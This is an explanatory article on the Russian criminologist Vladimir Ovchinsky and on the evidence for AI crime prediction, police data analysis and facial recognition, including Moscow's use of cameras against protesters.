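# Vladimir Ovchinsky on AI in policing: crime prediction, facial recognition and surveillance

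## Who Vladimir Ovchinsky is and how he writes about police technology

Vladimir Semyonovich Ovchinsky (born in Moscow in 1955) is a Russian criminologist, a retired police major general and a former head of the Russian bureau of Interpol. He holds a doctorate of sciences in law, the higher of Russia's two research degrees. He writes about crime and technology for general readers, in books and in a column for the newspaper *Zavtra* ("Tomorrow"). His subjects include the use of AI in police work to forecast crime, search police records and recognise faces. Many of his columns retell articles from the American press, so readers looking for his own views first have to work out which sentences are his.

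### The technologies

Predictive policing means using past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. The software looks for patterns in the type, place and time of earlier offences. A place-based forecast ranks small areas by the crime expected there over a short period, so that commanders can decide where to send patrols. A person-based risk score estimates how likely a named person is to commit or suffer a crime. Both depend on police records, which cover only part of the crime that occurs. If police send patrols where crime is forecast, the patrols record more crime there, and those records shape the next forecast. Researchers call this a feedback loop.

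Big-data investigation means joining and searching large sets of records, such as calls, payments and travel, to find suspects or links. Joining relies on a detail the sets share, usually a name, a number or a time and place, and a wrong join can attach one person's history to another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Analysis in Crime Prevention and Combat*, George-Marius Țical, a retired Romanian colonel and professor, makes the usual argument for this method, which is that the volume of data now often overwhelms traditional investigative methods and that machine learning (software that infers its rules from examples) can get through it quickly. This argument is about speed and doesn't address whether the links found are correct.

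Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts it into a list of numbers and scores how similar that list is to those of stored faces. An operator sets a threshold, and any score above it produces an alert. Police can run a single photograph against an archive after a crime, or connect live cameras to a watchlist, the set of stored faces that the system searches for. Lowering the threshold identifies more of the people on the watchlist but also produces more false matches, which are alerts that name the wrong person.

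### Career

Ovchinsky has spent most of his career in or near Russia's Interior Ministry (MVD), which runs the police. He graduated with honours from the ministry's academy in Omsk in 1976, served in the Moscow region police until 1986, and then spent six years at the ministry's research institute. From 1995 to 1997 he was an assistant to the minister. For the next two years he headed the Interpol bureau, through which Russian police exchange requests and records with forces abroad.

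He then left for a while, working as a journalist at the weekly *Moskovskiye Novosti* from 1999 to 2001 and as a vice-president of SUAL, an aluminium company, until 2002. From 2004 to 2011 he advised the chairman of the Constitutional Court, which decides whether Russian laws respect the constitution, including its guarantees of privacy. He later became an adviser to the interior minister and has also advised the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance. He knows police records first-hand and has worked close to constitutional law, but his training is in law and policing, so he has no more authority than any other well-read outsider on how an algorithm works or how often it errs.

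Ovchinsky was a familiar press commentator before he began writing about AI. Osobaya Bukva's *Владимир Овчинский* (2011), an author profile on a Russian political website, introduces him as a criminologist and vice-president of the Union of Criminalists and Criminologists. Over the following winter the site's editors asked him about a doubling of crimes against police officers, officials' claims of success against militants in the North Caucasus, and the siege in which French police killed the Toulouse gunman Mohamed Merah. They also asked him about an Interior Ministry forecast that crime would worsen as the state lost authority, a kind of forecast the ministry routinely made well before anyone proposed using AI for it.

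Ovchinsky also belongs to the Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank that the novelist Alexander Prokhanov founded in 2012 and chairs. According to Olga Dolgina (2025) in *В поисках консенсуса* ("In Search of Consensus"), the club presents itself as a synthesis of Russian "statists", from socialists and Soviet patriots to monarchists and Orthodox conservatives. Marlene Laruelle (2016), in *The Izborsky Club, or the New Conservative Avant‐Garde in Russia*, argues that the club was the first body to unite a large group of self-described nationalists and anti-liberals to influence the authorities. She writes that Russian think tanks of this kind offer a range of "products", which the authorities can sample, make official or reject.

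Prokhanov is also the editor-in-chief of *Zavtra*, a far-right paper that mixes nationalism with hostility to capitalism, so the club and the column have the same patron. This is some evidence of who Ovchinsky's readers and associates are, but much weaker evidence of his opinion of any particular police technology. The club's members range from socialists to monarchists and have no obvious common position on cameras. Ovchinsky also belongs to the Council for Foreign and Defence Policy, an older and more conventional body of foreign-policy specialists.

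### Books

Most of Ovchinsky's longer writing on technology and crime is in four books published from 2017 to 2019. He wrote two of them alone: *Технологии будущего против криминала* ("Technologies of the Future against Crime") and *Криминология цифрового мира* ("Criminology of the Digital World"), a textbook for master's students. He wrote the other two, *Искусственный интеллект. Большие данные. Преступность* ("Artificial Intelligence. Big Data. Crime") and *Искусственный интеллект. Этика и право* ("Artificial Intelligence. Ethics and Law"), with Elena Larina, a Russian analyst who specialises in competitive intelligence, the legal gathering of information about business rivals.

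The subjects range from police tools to crime in a digital society and the rules that should govern AI. The views in the two joint books are as much Larina's as Ovchinsky's. Both books predate the chatbots and AI agents of the 2020s, so his 2026 columns deal with a very different technology.

### Stated and relayed views

A stated view is one Ovchinsky expresses in his own voice, in a signed text or a quoted interview. A relayed view is a claim he reports from another author without saying he shares it. Retelling an article is evidence that he thought Russian readers should know about it, but only weak evidence that he agrees, since a columnist may pass on an argument because it is alarming or because it shows how Americans think.

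In practice, it is easy to lose track of which words are Ovchinsky's and which are his source's. On 28 October 2026 *Zavtra* published his column *ИИ с думой о будущем* (2026) ("AI with the Future in Mind"). It opens with the question of whether, if AI is going to change the world, the people who build it will also control our imagination. This is followed by a passage in quotation marks to the effect that the leading technology companies now compete above all for the right to predict the future. A short sentence, plainly Ovchinsky's own, then names the source as an essay by Linda Kinstler in *The New York Times* of 26 October. The column continues for many paragraphs in Kinstler's voice, with quotation marks only around the words of people Kinstler quotes.

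Kinstler complains that a few executives have taken possession of the future. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a manifesto in August promising individuals more power if Meta leads the way. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September that people might gain a larger share in the future or lose control of it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to delay what is coming by a year or two. Kinstler thinks all three claim privileged knowledge and treat the spread of AI as settled. Kinstler contrasts them with the British philosopher Jonathan White, who regards an open future as a "democratic resource" because people have to be able to imagine an unlikely alternative before they can fight for it, as the abolitionists did.

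Kinstler then turns to the Cold War, when Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at the RAND Corporation, developed scenario planning in the 1950s to prepare the US Air Force for a possible thermonuclear war. In the 1960s the sociologist Daniel Bell led a Commission on the Year 2000, which asked, among other things, whether computers would take over much routine intellectual work. Kinstler argues that this drive to quantify and forecast deprived individuals of influence over public affairs, and that it popularised a fixed set of possibilities, ranked by likelihood, in place of an open future.

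That verdict on prediction is Kinstler's, though it could be mistaken for the view of Ovchinsky, a police general. When the column quotes the historian Nils Gilman as saying that people felt their opportunities narrowing, it adds "told me", and "me" is Kinstler, who did the interview. The Russian version adds asterisks after the names of Meta and the Carnegie Corporation, which Russian media use to flag organisations under state bans or restrictions. The asterisks don't show what Ovchinsky thinks of the argument.

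Attribution is simpler in Ovchinsky's *Спецслужбы США после 11 сентября* ("US Intelligence Services after September 11"), published on 14 September 2026. He credits Nextgov/FCW, an American site that covers government technology and security. His retelling keeps phrases such as "in an interview with Nextgov/FCW", so it is clear that the former deputy directors of the CIA and the National Security Agency spoke to that site and not to him.

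This column also comes closer to police work, because it concerns agencies that fail to combine the information they hold. The official commission on the September 11 attacks found that agencies had held pieces of information that nobody put together. Congress responded in 2004 by creating the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to integrate the services' work. Lauren Goldman, who used to work there, recalls that officials stopped asking why they should share information and started asking why they should withhold it. James Clapper, who ran the office for more than six years, points out that it never had full authority over the agencies and worked partly by overseeing their funding.

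Michael Morell, who briefed President Bush on intelligence in 2001 and later became acting director of the CIA, attributes the failure mainly to a shortage of resources for collecting intelligence. The commission gave more weight to missed chances to share it or act on it. The same disagreement applies to any big-data investigation. Joining existing records could have exposed the plot if the commission is right, but not if Morell is right, because the decisive record did not exist. Russian readers get both positions secondhand.

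*Zavtra*'s labels are of limited help in identifying Ovchinsky's retellings. The site files his *ИИ и сознание* (2026) ("AI and Consciousness"), a column of 4 October, under "Translations". It retells a *Popular Mechanics* article about the researcher Jeff Stibel, who argues that cognition and consciousness evolved for different purposes, and that the common fear of an AI waking up rests on the mistaken idea that higher intelligence produces consciousness. The opening paragraph sets out this argument before the credit appears. The label "Translations" fits the column, but the site files the other September and October retellings under "author's blog", although they use the same method.

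### The Kuznetsov episode

Ovchinsky speaks for himself in an interview with the conservative Russian channel Tsargrad, which Life.ru's *«Американцам и китайцам не снилось»* (2026) ("Americans and Chinese Never Dreamed of It") summarised on 6 September. He recalled that the Soviet scientist Pobisk Kuznetsov had designed a "system for the mathematical management of society" that could run both the military sphere and the economy of a huge country. He said he already knew the term "artificial intelligence" at the time, and that the Soviet work was at a level neither Americans nor Chinese had dreamed of. The project needed approval from the country's leaders. In his account, it was stopped in 1988 for fear of a bad reaction in the West.

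Kuznetsov (1924–2000) was a chemist and philosopher who spent ten years in detention under Stalin and after. He worked with the systems analyst Spartak Nikanorov on network planning, a method that breaks a large project into tasks, maps which tasks must wait for others, and calculates which chain of tasks determines the finishing date. In 1970 the authorities arrested him again and held him in a psychiatric clinic until protests from the Academy of Sciences secured his release. Kuznetsov blamed the interior minister, Nikolai Shchelokov, whose police force Ovchinsky joined in 1976. Ovchinsky has called himself Kuznetsov's student, so he writes about him with some knowledge and an obvious loyalty.

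The ambition he describes fits the history of Soviet computing. In the early 1960s the cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a national computer network for managing the planned economy. In 1970 the leadership declined to fund it in full, in large part because the Finance Ministry resisted it. It is perfectly believable that another scientist proposed a similar scheme.

The claim of superiority is much harder to accept. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government chose to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, and Soviet hardware was still behind two decades later. By the early 1980s American companies were using expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to new cases. In 1986 researchers in the United States popularised the method still used to train neural networks for facial recognition. Kuznetsov could have had better ideas about planning than anyone in America,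 but Life.ru reports no machine, program or trial that would allow a comparison of working systems.

The 1988 decision can also be explained without Western involvement. A law that took effect that January gave state enterprises more freedom from central planners, so Mikhail Gorbachev's government had a domestic reason to turn down a system for directing the whole economy from the centre. Ovchinsky may remember correctly what people told him at the time, but without a document from the decision itself, his account remains a recollection.

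The Tsargrad interview is more useful as evidence of Ovchinsky's outlook than as history. In it, he takes pride in a plan to manage society by mathematics. Seven weeks later, in his October column, he retold an essay by Kinstler, who blames the quantifiers of the Cold War for taking public decisions out of citizens' hands. Readers who mistake the column for Ovchinsky's own opinion would attribute to him a distrust of forecasting that is hard to reconcile with the interview.

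## Crime prediction and the analysis of police data

A month before the Kinstler column, Ovchinsky retold another American report in *Как Си Цзиньпин планирует завоевать будущее* ("How Xi Jinping Plans to Conquer the Future"), a column of 26 September 2026. It credits Vivian Wang of *The New York Times*, who talked to AI researchers and entrepreneurs in China. The column opens with the aims of Xi's drive to master AI, which are to rebuild the economy, challenge the United States and keep society under control. It then describes a technology park where hundreds of companies develop chips and models with free computing power from the city government.

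This view is reported second-hand, and keeping society under control is a much wider aim than forecasting burglaries. Neither this column nor the Tsargrad interview shows what Ovchinsky thinks of PredPol, Chicago's list of likely gunmen and victims, or Palantir's police software. Anyone arguing for or against crime prediction has to address these systems, because they have the longest public record of any outside Russia.

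### Place-based forecasts

The American company PredPol sold the best-known place-based crime forecast. Its method relies on a burglary pattern that criminologists already knew. According to The Economist's *Predictive Policing*, a burglary in a quiet neighbourhood raises the risk to nearby properties, and that risk falls quickly if no further offences follow.

The software divides the city into squares about 150 metres across and estimates a crime rate for each one from its recorded offences, using a formula from earthquake science, where one tremor raises the chance of aftershocks:

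λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the number of offences expected per day in a square at time t, and μ is the square's long-run background rate. The sum runs over earlier offences in the square, at times tᵢ. θ is the average number of further offences that one offence triggers, and ω sets how fast the effect fades.

Suppose a square normally has one burglary every hundred days, so μ is 0.01. Let θ be 0.2 and ω be 0.1 per day. A burglary today adds 0.02 to the rate, which triples it to 0.03. A week later the addition has halved and the rate is about 0.02. After a month it is almost back to normal. Even at the peak rate, there will probably be no burglary in the square that day. The software ranks all the squares by their rates and marks the highest on a map, and officers spend their spare time on duty there.

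George Mohler and colleagues tested the method in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015). In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, a random draw decided each day whether patrols got a map from the algorithm or from a crime analyst. In two divisions of the Kent police in England, the researchers compared the accuracy of the two kinds of forecast. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect.

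This is a strong design, because it compared the algorithm with what police would otherwise have done. But Mohler and a co-author, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, so the best evidence for the product came from people with a stake in it. Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues ran an independent trial of a rival product, HunchLab, reported in *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2021). They randomly assigned police districts to different kinds of patrol. Marked cars in the predicted squares were associated with a 31% fall in expected property crime, but the squares had so few offences that the result was not statistically significant. Unmarked cars made no meaningful difference.

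Press reports of accuracy are hard to compare because they use two different measures. One is the share of crime that falls inside the forecast areas. The Economist reports that over four months in Kent, 8.5% of street crime fell inside PredPol's boxes, against 5% for police analysts' predictions. The other is the share of forecasts that come true, which can be very low even when the forecast is much better than chance. Suppose a city of 1,000 squares has ten offences a day, each in a different square. If the software marks 20 squares and one offence falls in them, it has caught 10% of the crime in 2% of the area, five times the share expected by chance, but only 5% of the marked squares had a crime.

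Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu used the second measure in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation for the American newsroom The Markup. They checked 23,631 predictions that the software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 against reported crimes of the predicted type, place and period. Fewer than 100 matched, under half of one percent. Judging whether the software beat an analyst would require the analyst's hit rate on the same days. Even without that comparison, the rate is poor for a patrol officer, who would have to visit more than 200 squares for each crime. A Plainfield police captain told the reporters that the department had hardly used the forecasts before dropping them.

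Kent ended its contract with PredPol in 2018, and Los Angeles stopped using the software in 2020, citing the cost. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, after SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and bought its patents.

The technique remained in use after the company closed. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted 32 British police forces that had used place-based forecasts and 11 that had used predictions about individuals. Amnesty argues that both reproduce racial profiling. Its report is good evidence of how widely the tools have spread, but Amnesty did not measure whether the forecasts were accurate or reduced crime.

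### The feedback loop

A feedback loop can distort a forecast. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year. Police have patrolled the first more heavily, so they have recorded 60 offences there and 40 in the second. A forecast trained on these records ranks the first district higher, so police send extra patrols there. The following year each district again has 100 offences, but because of the extra patrols, police record 70 in the first and still only 40 in the second. The next forecast uses these figures.

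The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 64%, although the true rates are equal. If the same thing happens again, the recorded counts will be 80 and 40, a share of 67%. A commander who looks only at the records will think the forecast was right each year.

Dividing recorded offences by patrol time would expose the error. If officers first spent 600 hours in the first district and 400 in the second, and later increased only the first to 700, they recorded one offence for every ten hours in both districts throughout. Correcting real data is harder, because patrols also deter crime and victims report many offences regardless of where the police are. The feedback loop is weak for car theft, which owners report for the insurance, but strong for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves.

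*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, by Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018), presents a mathematical model in which forecasts learn only from offences that patrols discover. In this model, a district with slightly more crime than its neighbour ends up with nearly all the patrols. The paper also shows that giving less weight to discoveries in heavily patrolled districts can prevent this.

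In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The study was a simulation, and PredPol said that its product wasn't meant for drug crime. The result shows what the algorithm does with biased records, but not how biased the records of burglary or car theft are.

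The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) is based on more than 5.9 million real PredPol predictions that Markup and Gizmodo reporters found on an unsecured server. The neighbourhoods where the software suggested few patrols tended to be whiter and better off, and many went years without any predictions. By The Markup's count, the software may have directed patrols affecting more than one in 33 Americans between 2018 and 2021.

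The pattern could have come from real differences in crime, differences in how crime was recorded, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the predictions alone. PredPol said in its defence that it used no data on race. This is a weak defence in a segregated city, where an address provides much of the same information.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham and two colleagues re-examined the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts' maps. This suggests that the software did not make arrests more biased. It can't show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts and the algorithm worked from the same police records and could share the same bias.

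### Person-based risk scores

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was an attempt to forecast who would be involved in shootings. The 2013 pilot used arrest records to find people who had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or who had been arrested with one of those people. The reasoning was that gun violence spreads through social networks. The software ranked people by these ties, and district commanders received the top-ranked names for preventive contact. Later versions gave each person a score of up to 500, based on factors such as age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence, and past injuries from shootings.

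Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They matched the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and looked at the trend in homicides across the city. The programme had no visible effect on the city's homicides. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list for leads when they had a case to close.

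Three of the 405 people killed in the city in the following year were on the list. Chicago's population was about 2.7 million, so someone on the list was nearly fifty times as likely to be killed as the average resident. The list still missed more than 99% of the victims, and 423 of the 426 people on it were not killed. The ranking did identify people in danger, but it was close to useless to an officer trying to predict what would happen to any one of them.

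The evaluation doesn't show whether a risk score could work if it came with better help. Commanders had little guidance on what to do with the names, so the trial tested a forecast together with a vague response to it. A score that led to a job offer or a move to a safer address might have helped.

The Chicago police retired the list in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable, that officers were poorly trained to use them, and that arrests that never led to a conviction could count against people.

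New Orleans tried something similar, but less publicly. Winston (2018) reported in The Verge that Palantir, an American data-analysis company, had supplied software to a secretive police programme there. The software traced people's ties to gang members, their criminal histories and their social media, and estimated how likely they were to commit violence or become a victim of it. Even city council members did not know that the city had any relationship with the company, so residents had no practical way to challenge a score. A week later, the Harvard Civil Rights-Civil Liberties Law Review's *Minority Report* (2018) used the case to argue that predictive policing in general should be questioned. The city let the contract lapse that spring.

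Governments are still exploring crime prediction. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice was studying whether official records could be used to predict who would commit murder. The ministry said the project was for research only.

### Big-data investigation

Palantir's main police product, Gotham, joins records so that officers can search them together. An investigation usually begins with a known detail, such as a name. The software searches arrest reports, vehicle registers, phone data and other files for the same person and merges the entries that appear to match. It then links people, cars, addresses and events, and gives the officer a profile, a network diagram and a map. The officer can follow any link to the next person.

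NACDL's *Big Data Analytics and Policing*, a set of training slides from the American association of criminal defence lawyers, describes a simple case in which police connect a name to a number plate, then search the records of automatic plate readers to find out where the car has been. The link from the car to the person is weak, because a plate reader records a vehicle and the owner may have lent it to someone else. If the software has also merged the records of two people with the same name, it will attribute the car and its movements to the wrong person.

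Police will wrongly flag many more people when they search a whole population than when they check a single suspect. Suppose a search of a million people finds all ten members of a gang and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. It will flag about 1,010 people, 99% of them innocent. Detectives can still use the list as a starting point, but it is dangerous for police to raid someone only because their name is on it.

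Danish police use POL-INTEL, a local version of Palantir's Gotham, and several German states also use the company's software. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws on automated data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional. It objected that the laws let police build detailed profiles, including of people with no connection to a crime, without first requiring a sufficiently concrete danger, but it did not forbid automated analysis itself.

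The former German data protection commissioner Ulrich Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* ("Transparent Citizens, Dependent State"), adds an objection that better laws on searching would not remove. Kelber thinks such systems shift power from citizens to the state, and from the democratically controlled state to private companies, which may be outside Europe. He wants security agencies to have better technology, but with firm limits and with open systems that outsiders can inspect and that are subject only to European law. The argument about dependence should appeal to Russian officials as much as to German ones. Even if a state wrote its own software, Kelber's argument about citizens would still apply.

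China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang is state-run software of this kind. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained and reverse-engineered a police app connected to the platform. The app collected details ranging from blood type to electricity use, and directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as avoiding the neighbours or often using the back door. Authorities sent some of those people to detention camps. Greater accuracy would not justify the system, because the behaviour it looked for was not criminal. The platform also shows what keeping society under control, an aim Ovchinsky relays from Wang's report, can mean in practice.

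### The presumption of innocence and the EU ban

A risk score gives police a reason to treat someone differently for something that person has not done. Defenders reply that police have always watched likely offenders, and that a score only makes an officer's hunch consistent and open to checking. This argument is fair when the score leads to an offer of help, but much weaker when it leads to searches and arrests, especially if the person can't see or contest the score.

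The usual safeguard is to leave the decision to a human. The Hungarian research paper *Forecasting Crime* argues that AI can give a more precise profile in time and space, while a person keeps the final interpretation. In Chicago, however, humans made every decision about the people on the list, and the additional arrests still happened. Human review helps only if the reviewer has independent evidence and is willing to overrule the software.

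Ovchinsky has not directly answered this objection in his known statements. He advised the Constitutional Court for seven years, so he is almost certainly familiar with the principle. His praise for Kuznetsov's system concerned managing an economy and military affairs, which does not imply that he supports using computers to identify future criminals.

The European Union has turned part of the objection into law. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, bans selling, putting into service or using an AI system to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The act's preamble ties the ban to the presumption of innocence and gives nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics.

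The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A detective who has a witness and a fingerprint may therefore use software to help weigh the case, but the ban covers a list that scores people on their background alone. A mixed system, which adds some facts about conduct to a profile, is harder to classify, and police forces have an obvious incentive to build such systems.

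The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirmed that the ban generally does not cover place-based forecasts, because they assess areas rather than people. PredPol's maps would therefore remain lawful in the EU despite their feedback loop. A big-data search for links is also lawful under this article unless it is used to make a prediction about a person from a profile alone. Data protection law and national constitutions still limit such searches.

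The ban on individual crime prediction has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The act treats several other police uses as high-risk, so they are legal but carry duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, which were due to start in August 2026, but left the ban in place.

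## Facial recognition and camera surveillance

Ovchinsky does not assess facial recognition in the Tsargrad interview or the 2026 columns described above, where he claims no benefits for it, acknowledges no dangers and presents no foreign camera network as a model. The closest he comes to an assessment is a passage he relays from Wang about keeping Chinese society under control. His four books on technology and crime all came out before Moscow police began using cameras to help detain large numbers of protesters in 2021. The evidence has to come from the police forces that use the technology, above all Moscow's.

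### How face matching works

In a live search, a detector finds the faces in each video frame, and a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, often 512. Engineers train the network on many photographs of each person until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. ICT.Moscow's *Face Recognition in the City Video Surveillance System* describes this process in Moscow, where the watchlist contains pictures of wanted people.

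A common way to compare two lists is cosine similarity:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as arrows in space. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. If each face had only two numbers, a passer-by at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a stored face at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against one at (1, 0). If the operator has set the threshold at 0.9, only the first comparison produces an alert. An officer then looks at both pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

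The probability that the two pictures show the same person depends not only on the score but also on how many faces the software has compared and how likely the wanted person was to be there.

A search after a crime compares one face with an archive that may hold millions. INTERPOL's *Facial Recognition* describes the procedure for the agency's database, set up in 2016, long after Ovchinsky had left its Russian bureau. The software returns a "candidate" list of the most similar faces, and trained officers check them by eye. They have more time than an officer at a metro barrier, but their task is harder because an archive of millions is likely to contain close lookalikes, and some face will rank as the most similar even if the culprit isn't in the archive.

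Anton Maltsev, a computer-vision specialist, explains in OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) that police can use phone billing data to narrow a facial recognition search from the whole of Moscow to the tens of thousands of people who were near the scene. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000. A search of 13 million residents would give about 130 false candidates, while a search of 30,000 people would usually give none. But to run the smaller search, police have to collect data on the movements of those 30,000 people.

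### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 faces in a day and 100 of them belong to wanted people. The system finds 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. That gives 90 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 47% of the alerts are right. As in the search for gang members, innocent people far outnumber the wanted, here by almost 10,000 to one.

Raising the threshold might cut the false alert rate to one in 100,000 and the share of wanted people found to 80%. Police would then get 80 correct alerts and ten false ones, so 89% of alerts would be correct, but they would miss ten more wanted people. The share of correct alerts also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If only ten passed the cameras at the original setting, police would get nine correct alerts and still about 100 false ones.

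### Error rates in Britain and the United States

London's results are much better than those in the example. In its annual report on live facial recognition, the Metropolitan Police counted 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, after scanning more than three million faces. It recorded ten false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces. Eight of the ten involved Black people, which is worrying, but ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely.

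These figures leave out the wanted people whom the cameras missed, since nobody knows how many walked by. Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured the miss rate by putting volunteers on a watchlist and sending them past the cameras. It reported in 2023 that the software found 89% of them at the force's usual threshold. Longer watchlists produce more false matches, because each added face is another that an innocent person may resemble. The software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 when it held 1,000.

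The laboratory found larger problems in the software that British police use to search custody photographs after a crime. In results the Home Office published in December 2025, the software at a low threshold returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold to reduce the bias. The Guardian reported that they reversed the change after forces, which knew about the bias, complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

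INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* reports the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth documented in the United States after a false match. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, takes the count from its American member, the ACLU. Fourteen is a minimum, because the count includes only cases that became public. There is no national total of police searches, so the count does not give an error rate.

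An earlier case on the list shows how human review can fail. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches, after software matched a blurred image from a shop camera with an old driving-licence photograph. Before the arrest, police showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. The contractor had seen only the video, not the theft, so the identification repeated the software's comparison and added no independent evidence.

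### Moscow's camera system

Moscow connected more than 3,000 street cameras to facial recognition in September 2017. During the football World Cup the following year, about 500 cameras used software from the Russian company NtechLab. Sergey Chemezov, the head of the state corporation Rostec, later said the software had enabled police to detain about 180 people in several cities.

The city's own account, mos.ru's *Moscow has one of the world’s largest CCTV systems with face recognition*, puts the number of connected cameras at over 160,000. It says the software can estimate a person's age and gender and help police reconstruct a suspect's movements. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*, which retells a Reuters investigation, gives a much lower figure, with facial recognition on at least 3,000 of 160,000 cameras in total. The lower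 figure is close to the one from the 2017 launch, so it may be out of date.

The technology has spread well beyond Moscow. The investigative outlet VSquare reports that NtechLab's software was running in 60 Russian regions by October 2023, up from five in 2021. Leaked documents show that the presidential administration planned to spend at least 11.2 billion roubles on the system from 2024 to 2026.

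Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, told the state news channel Vesti on 29 November 2026 that the city had 60 times fewer burglaries, partly thanks to AI, and that car theft had practically disappeared. He gave no starting year and no comparison with other cities. Burglary and car theft have also fallen in many places without a camera system like Moscow's, as locks and immobilisers improved and criminals moved to phone and internet fraud. The cameras may well have helped by deterring burglars who expected to be filmed at the entrance, but measuring their effect would require comparing similar districts that got cameras at different times.

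Chemezov's 180 detentions and Sobyanin's burglary figures also come without a count of false alerts, so Moscow's error rate remains unknown. The software itself is good. OVD-Info notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests facial recognition worldwide, had ranked algorithms by NtechLab and another Moscow supplier, VisionLabs, just behind China's. But these tests compare algorithms on the same sets of images, so they can't show how often a particular police force stops the wrong person on a crowded platform.

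In April 2026, police in St Petersburg detained the rock singer Dmitry Galyaminsky because a facial recognition system had identified him as the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition System to Track Ukrainians Wanted for Arrest*. A check of his documents revealed the error. The two men look alike, so an officer who compared only their faces could easily have made the same mistake.

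Some products do more than check faces against a list of wanted people. IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* found that four companies supplying the Russian government, including NtechLab and VisionLabs, offered software that sorts faces by ethnicity. One of the four removed the feature after Reuters asked about it. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a Financial Times report on newer tools that search video using a plain-language description, such as two men handing over a bag, which means a search can begin without a face or a name.

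### Use against protesters

Political activists encountered the system early on. Light (2019) reports in *Russia Is Building One of the World’s Largest Facial Recognition Networks* that a policeman stopped Mikhail Aksel, a 21-year-old opposition activist, in a Moscow metro station in August 2018. The officer told him that the station's security system had identified him as a wanted criminal.

The practice grew in 2021. OVD-Info, a Russian group that documents political arrests and helps detainees, recorded at least 454 detentions that year that took place after a protest had ended. Of these, 363 followed the 21 April rally in support of opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Police made few arrests in Moscow during the rally, but went to people's homes over the next few days. About 6,000 people attended by the official count, so most were never charged.

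Police can also identify people from social media or know them by sight, so not all 454 cases involved facial recognition. The evidence that police used it is often indirect. Some case files contain a picture from a city camera beside a passport photograph, with a similarity score. The score for Dmitry Ivanov, a student activist who was wearing a medical mask, was 77.87%. A lawyer whom OVD-Info consulted found no rule on how high a score must be before police may act on it. Sergei Obukhov, a Communist member of parliament, learned of his match when police showed him a phone with a video image next to his old photograph.

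In 2022 police began to use the cameras before protests as well. OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) counts 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters by August 2023. In 141 of them, police made a "preventive" detention of someone who might protest, often on a public holiday, whether or not anyone had planned a demonstration. The count is a minimum because it covers only cases known to OVD-Info, and police files rarely mention the technology.

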